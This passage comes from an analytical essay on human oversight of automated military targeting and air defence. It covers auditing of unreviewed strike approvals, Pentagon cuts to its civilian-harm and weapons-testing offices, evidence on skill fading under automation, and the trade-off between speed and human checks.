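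Auditors can find other approvals that lacked real review by checking ones nobody has complained about. If 5% of approvals had no real review behind them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The auditors would have to repeat the review with the original evidence and enough time, because they cannot tell from a log alone whether the officer was thinking. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) recommends records that auditors can check and compulsory human checkpoints when a conflict might escalate, but its authors have not tested these measures.

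### Cutting the people who check

The United States has been cutting the offices that do some of this work. In 2025 the Pentagon began dismantling the civilian-harm programme set up under the previous administration, and by the time of the Minab strike it had cut the programme's staff by about 90%. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports that Hegseth wants "maximum lethality" and has dismissed rules meant to limit civilian harm as "stupid rules of engagement". In the same article, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch responds that focusing solely on lethality is incompatible with protecting civilians.

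In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 46 people. Congress created the office in the 1980s to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Hegseth said a review had found redundant and non-essential work there that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

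The Pentagon's reasons have some merit. Restrictive rules can put soldiers at risk, and the Army, Navy and Air Force run their own tests. However, the services also want the weapons they are testing, which gives them a motive to accept easy trials. Civilian-harm specialists restrain commanders, but they also help find out what is in a building, and hitting a school does not make the force more lethal to its enemy. A smaller office might cope if the Pentagon were buying fewer autonomous systems, but its purchases are increasing.

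### Does moral skill fade?

Some of the harm from automation may take years to appear. Ringquist and Thompson warn that commanders who defer to machines will lose practical wisdom. The philosopher Shannon Vallor had made a similar argument earlier. Her *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) argues that people may lose moral skill, or never acquire it, if they no longer face real choices and correct their own mistakes. She had already applied this idea to armed forces. She also thought that well-designed technology could strengthen moral skill.

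There is good evidence that other skills fade. According to an Army briefing on the 2003 shootings, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The Army's choice of training caused this at least as much as automation did. A study of doctors in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) is closer to Vallor's worry. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI. The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed too.

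These studies tested how well people spot growths, which is not a moral judgement, so they do not show that officers who use AI become worse at weighing civilian lives. Practice can also teach bad habits, as the use of body counts did in Vietnam. Armies could test Vallor's claim by giving the same difficult cases, without software, to officers who had spent a year with AI advice and to similar officers who had not, then counting how many in each group ask who lives in the building. Until someone does this, regular exercises without the software are a precaution that would add little work, because officers need them anyway in case the network fails.

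### The price in speed

The most serious objection to all this is that an attack can come too fast for a person to assess every missile. If 20 missiles arrive within four minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to assess each, she can assess only eight. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks that defence against such an attack requires a high level of automation, and that people who trust the machine too little can also get their own side killed.

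His history includes an example of excessive caution. After the second shooting in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule practically took Patriot out of the war. The rule caused no deaths, but only because Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

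Most of the practices described here take no time during an attack, because crews train and engineers test beforehand, and auditors work afterwards. Even in rocket defence, an officer can decide in advance where and for how long the automatic mode may run, and check that no friendly aircraft will cross the area. Extra reviewers make a careful process faster, because they can review several targets at once.

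Delay matters when a second look, a legal opinion or a refusal comes just before a strike. An army should then compare what it would lose by waiting with what it might learn. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado would probably have discovered their mistake if they had waited briefly, but waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile. When a building has been on a target list for years, half an hour of checking usually gives the enemy no advantage, and the staff can do it before the war begins.
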